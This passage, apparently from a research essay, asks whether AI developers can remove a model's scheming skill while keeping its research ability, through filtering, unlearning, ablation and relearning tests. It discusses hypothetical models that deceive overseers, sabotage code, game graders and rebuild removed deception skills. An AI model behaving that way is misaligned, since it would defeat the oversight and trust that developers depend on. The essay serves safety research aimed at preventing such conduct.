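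A developer could instead withhold a narrower subject. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out material on how developers test and monitor models, and they expect their results to extend to it. This might leave a model good at lying in general but ignorant of its overseers. However, much safety research is about testing and monitoring models. A model that knew nothing about this might still design a faster network, but it would be a poor assistant for the work developers most want to automate safely.

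Filtering became more effective as the models grew, though the largest was small by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a skill from the few examples the filter misses.

### Removing a skill from a trained model

Removal starts with a model that already has both skills. Researchers may train it to forget one of them (unlearning), or switch off or overwrite some of its components (ablation). The invented scores below show a model before and after two removals, each done on a fresh copy.

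| Copy of the model | Research score | Scheming score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 80 | 70 |
| After removing components chosen for research | 30 | 65 |
| After removing components chosen for scheming | 76 | 20 |

Removing the research components lowers the research score by 50 points and the scheming score by 5, a spillover of 0.1. Removing the scheming components lowers the scheming score by 50 points and the research score by 4, a spillover of 0.08. Each removal mostly affects its own target, so the table shows a double dissociation, like the one in patients with brain injuries. As with the patients, damage to a single shared ability could not explain both results, because the copy that is worse at research is the better of the two at scheming.

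The middle row matters even to a developer who only wants a harmless research assistant, because it is evidence against another explanation of the bottom row. If scheming needs more of some shared ability than research does, mild damage to that ability would also produce the bottom row. The model would then regain its scheming skill as soon as the developer improved the shared ability, for instance by making the network larger.

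The small changes in the table matter as much as the large ones, and they are harder to measure. With 100 attempts at scheming before the removal and 100 after it, an observed fall from 70 to 65 per cent is compatible with a true change anywhere between a gain of 8 points and a loss of 18. Narrowing that to 3 points either way would take about 1,900 attempts on each copy. Evaluators could use fewer attempts if they gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results task by task. They should also remove the same number of randomly chosen components from another copy, since damage of any kind may lower both scores.

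*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like this on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every question came in two versions with different answers. In one pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to say how he feels.

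For each task, the researchers estimated which 0.1 per cent of neurons, the small units inside the network, mattered most for the answer. While the model did a different task, they replaced those neurons' values with the values from the other version of the question. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Kind of task | Loss from overwriting neurons for the same kind of task | Loss from overwriting neurons for other kinds |
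|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning separates cleanly from the rest, but social reasoning does not. With only nine social tasks, chance would produce a difference as large as that between 7.9 and 3.7 about 15 per cent of the time. Changing the social neurons also hurt social tasks (7.9 points) more than other tasks (2.0), but this difference was not quite significant either. So the experiment is good evidence that a model's formal reasoning can suffer while most of its other abilities survive, but weaker evidence that social reasoning can be removed while the rest is kept, which is closer to what a developer would want.

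Removing more of a skill also did more damage to other skills. In one of the Qwen models, overwriting the top 0.05 per cent of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points on tasks of the same kind and by 1.2 points on others, a spillover of about 0.08. Overwriting the top 5 per cent lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a spillover of about 0.39. A developer who wanted to be sure of eliminating a skill would probably have to accept a larger loss in other skills.

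An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for "social" units, which were more active during stories about false beliefs than during stories about outdated photographs, and "maths" units, which were more active during hard sums than easy ones. They then switched off the top 1 per cent of each kind in 11 language models. On all three theory-of-mind tests, switching off the "maths" units reduced performance more than switching off the "social" units.

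This might mean that mindreading depends on mathematical ability. But switching off the units selected for a task harmed performance on it no more than switching off random units, so the method probably failed to find the units that mattered. A unit can be active during a task without affecting the answer. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so their experiment is better evidence.

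### Skills that come back

A model may seem to have lost a skill when it has only stopped using it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who found that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more training can bring back an ability that seemed lost.

How quickly a model relearns a subject is a better measure of what it retained than a single test is. If the model needed 100 million tokens to learn the subject the first time but only 5 million to relearn it, about 95 per cent of the original learning was in some sense still there. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory for nonsense syllables in a similar way in the 1880s.

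Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models, which had never learned from the medical tokens, with a model that had learned medicine and then unlearned it. The unlearned model did worse at first on medical text, so anyone relying on that test alone would have concluded that it knew less medicine. But at the largest size, it needed only about a thirteenth as much retraining as the filtered model to catch up with an ordinary model. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that filtering resisted retraining more than ten times better than methods applied to finished models.

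The most useful check for research and scheming may be to remove the scheming skill and then train the model on research alone. If scheming returned, a developer would undo the removal by continuing to improve the model. If research improved without scheming returning, the two skills would be separable in a way that could survive normal development.

Developers can also plan from the start to remove a skill. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data, so that the network learns a skill in one part that the developer can later delete. Someone has to decide beforehand which data train which skill. That is feasible for a subject such as virology but much harder for debugging, which is useful both for repairing code and for sabotaging it.

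### Shared components and saved checkpoints

If the same components affect both skills, researchers have reason to expect that removing one skill will damage the other. Han and colleagues listed the most important neurons for each task and compared the lists in pairs. For two tasks of the same kind, 12.9 per cent of the neurons on either list were on both. For tasks of different kinds, the figure was 3.0 per cent, and the researchers describe the sets as largely distinct.

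But 3.0 per cent is far more than chance would produce. If each list contains a random fraction $f$ of all neurons, the expected overlap is

$$\frac{f^2}{2f - f^2} = \frac{f}{2 - f}$$

which is about 0.05 per cent when $f$ is 0.001. The real overlap between different kinds of task is about 60 times as large. Part of the excess arises because the important neurons cluster in the same layers of the network, but some neurons do seem to serve several kinds of reasoning. A count of shared neurons also can't show how much each skill depends on them.

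*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) found that theory of mind uses some of the same parts of a model as pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what people mean beyond what they literally say. A research assistant needs pragmatic reasoning to follow vague instructions, so deleting the parts that a schemer uses to predict its overseers might leave a model that takes requests too literally.

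Developers can also test checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to see when each skill appears. Suppose four checkpoints score 20, 40, 60 and 80 in research and 20, 22, 58 and 60 in scheming. Research rose by 20 points each time, while scheming made 36 of its 40 points of gain between the second and third checkpoints. The two sets of scores still have a correlation of about 0.92. If the developer added negotiation games between the second and third checkpoints, the games are a plausible cause of the jump in scheming. To test this, the developer could go back to the second checkpoint and repeat the next stage of training without the games.

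*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) followed successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model during training. Later versions did more "metagaming", or reasoning about the test and how it is graded, which is one ingredient of scheming. However, they rarely recognised a test and then explicitly chose against what the grader wanted, and there was no matching rise in that behaviour. These results measure what the models tend to do, so they don't show how well the models could have deceived the grader.

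During a single training run, one skill can improve while a closely related one gets worse. In the experiment on hidden-role games, training beyond 180 steps raised the model's win rate in the games it practised from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent, while its win rate in unfamiliar games fell from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent. Someone who tested only the practised games would have thought the model was still improving at social games in general.

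### Whether a general reasoner could rebuild a missing skill

If a developer removed a model's scheming skill and left its reasoning intact, the separation might last only until the model had a reason to deceive someone. The model might then work out how, just as an engineer who has never picked a lock could study one and find a way to open it.

An argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor supports this worry. He held that the mind's central systems can't be sealed off from one another, because any piece of knowledge might be relevant to any belief. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) quotes a later version of the argument, which holds that understanding other minds is "too much a matter of reasoning to be encapsulated". Predicting where a driver will park, for example, requires knowing about parking as well as drivers. If this is right, a model with good general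 reasoning and wide knowledge already has most of what it needs to understand its overseers.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the withheld knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt. An AI research assistant can usually read documents, so a developer can't count on it staying ignorant of a subject.

But a model that has read about a skill may still lack it. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that models did not reliably learn to play hidden-role games when they were rewarded only for winning. The result of a game gives little information about which remark won it. The models did better when the researchers also rewarded them for reading and influencing other players. A schemer trying to rebuild its skill would usually get even less feedback, because overseers don't tell it which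 lies they believed.

Rebuilding a missing skill may also leave traces in the model's written reasoning. Rathi and Radford note that a model without trained knowledge of a subject will have to reason about it at length, which gives monitors more to examine. A model that had practised deception might lie without much visible reasoning. So even a temporary separation of the two skills could help overseers, provided the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

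Evaluators can measure rebuilding by varying how long a model may think and what it may read. If its scheming score after removal is 20 with a minute of reasoning and 25 with a day, the separation is fairly robust. If the score rises from 20 to 65, the removal mainly slowed the model down. A more capable model would probably rebuild faster, so evaluators would need to recheck a reassuring result with each new generation.

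### Separation with effort and under ordinary training

A developer may be able to separate two skills that would otherwise have improved together. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction about language abilities, which could separate because someone designed the model that way or because training led to it. The filtering experiments are evidence about what deliberate effort can achieve. The transfer experiments and the results of Han and colleagues are more relevant to ordinary training, since nobody built the six models to keep their kinds of reasoning separate.

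Han and colleagues think skills separate because, when two skills share neurons, an update that improves one may spoil the other, so training tends to move them apart. The kinds of reasoning showed no such tendency in GPT-2, which failed nearly all the reasoning tasks. This suggests that separation develops as models become competent, and that experiments on very weak models could miss it. But two skills are under less pressure to separate when the same computation improves both, which may be true of finding a subtle bug and planting one.

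The stand-ins for scheming used so far probably make it look easier to separate from research than it is. They concern what people feel, believe or can be led to believe, which makes them closer to lying than to sabotage. Sabotage overlaps more with research than lying does, so it should be the harder part of scheming to separate, and experiments need to test it directly.

Even a very small spillover does not mean that scheming will stay low as research improves. The total change in scheming during a model's development is

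$$\Delta S = s\,\Delta R + E$$

where $\Delta R$ is the change in research skill, $s$ is the spillover and $E$ is the effect of everything else in the training. If research rises by 40 points and the spillover is 0.1, research training adds 4 points of scheming. If the developer also trains the model in negotiation, persuasive writing and computer security, and these add 30 points, scheming rises by 34. A forecaster who saw only the two totals would find the skills rising almost together, although research contributed very little to scheming.

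The same figures would be encouraging for a developer willing to change the rest of the training, and for some subjects the filtering itself takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, the more computationally demanding stage of their filter, used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training did. Their subject was clearly defined, and they could draw up a list of terms from a public collection of documents. No comparable collection covers everything that could teach a model to scheme. A successful separation in a specially trained model is therefore weak evidence about the next model a company releases, unless the company uses the same method.
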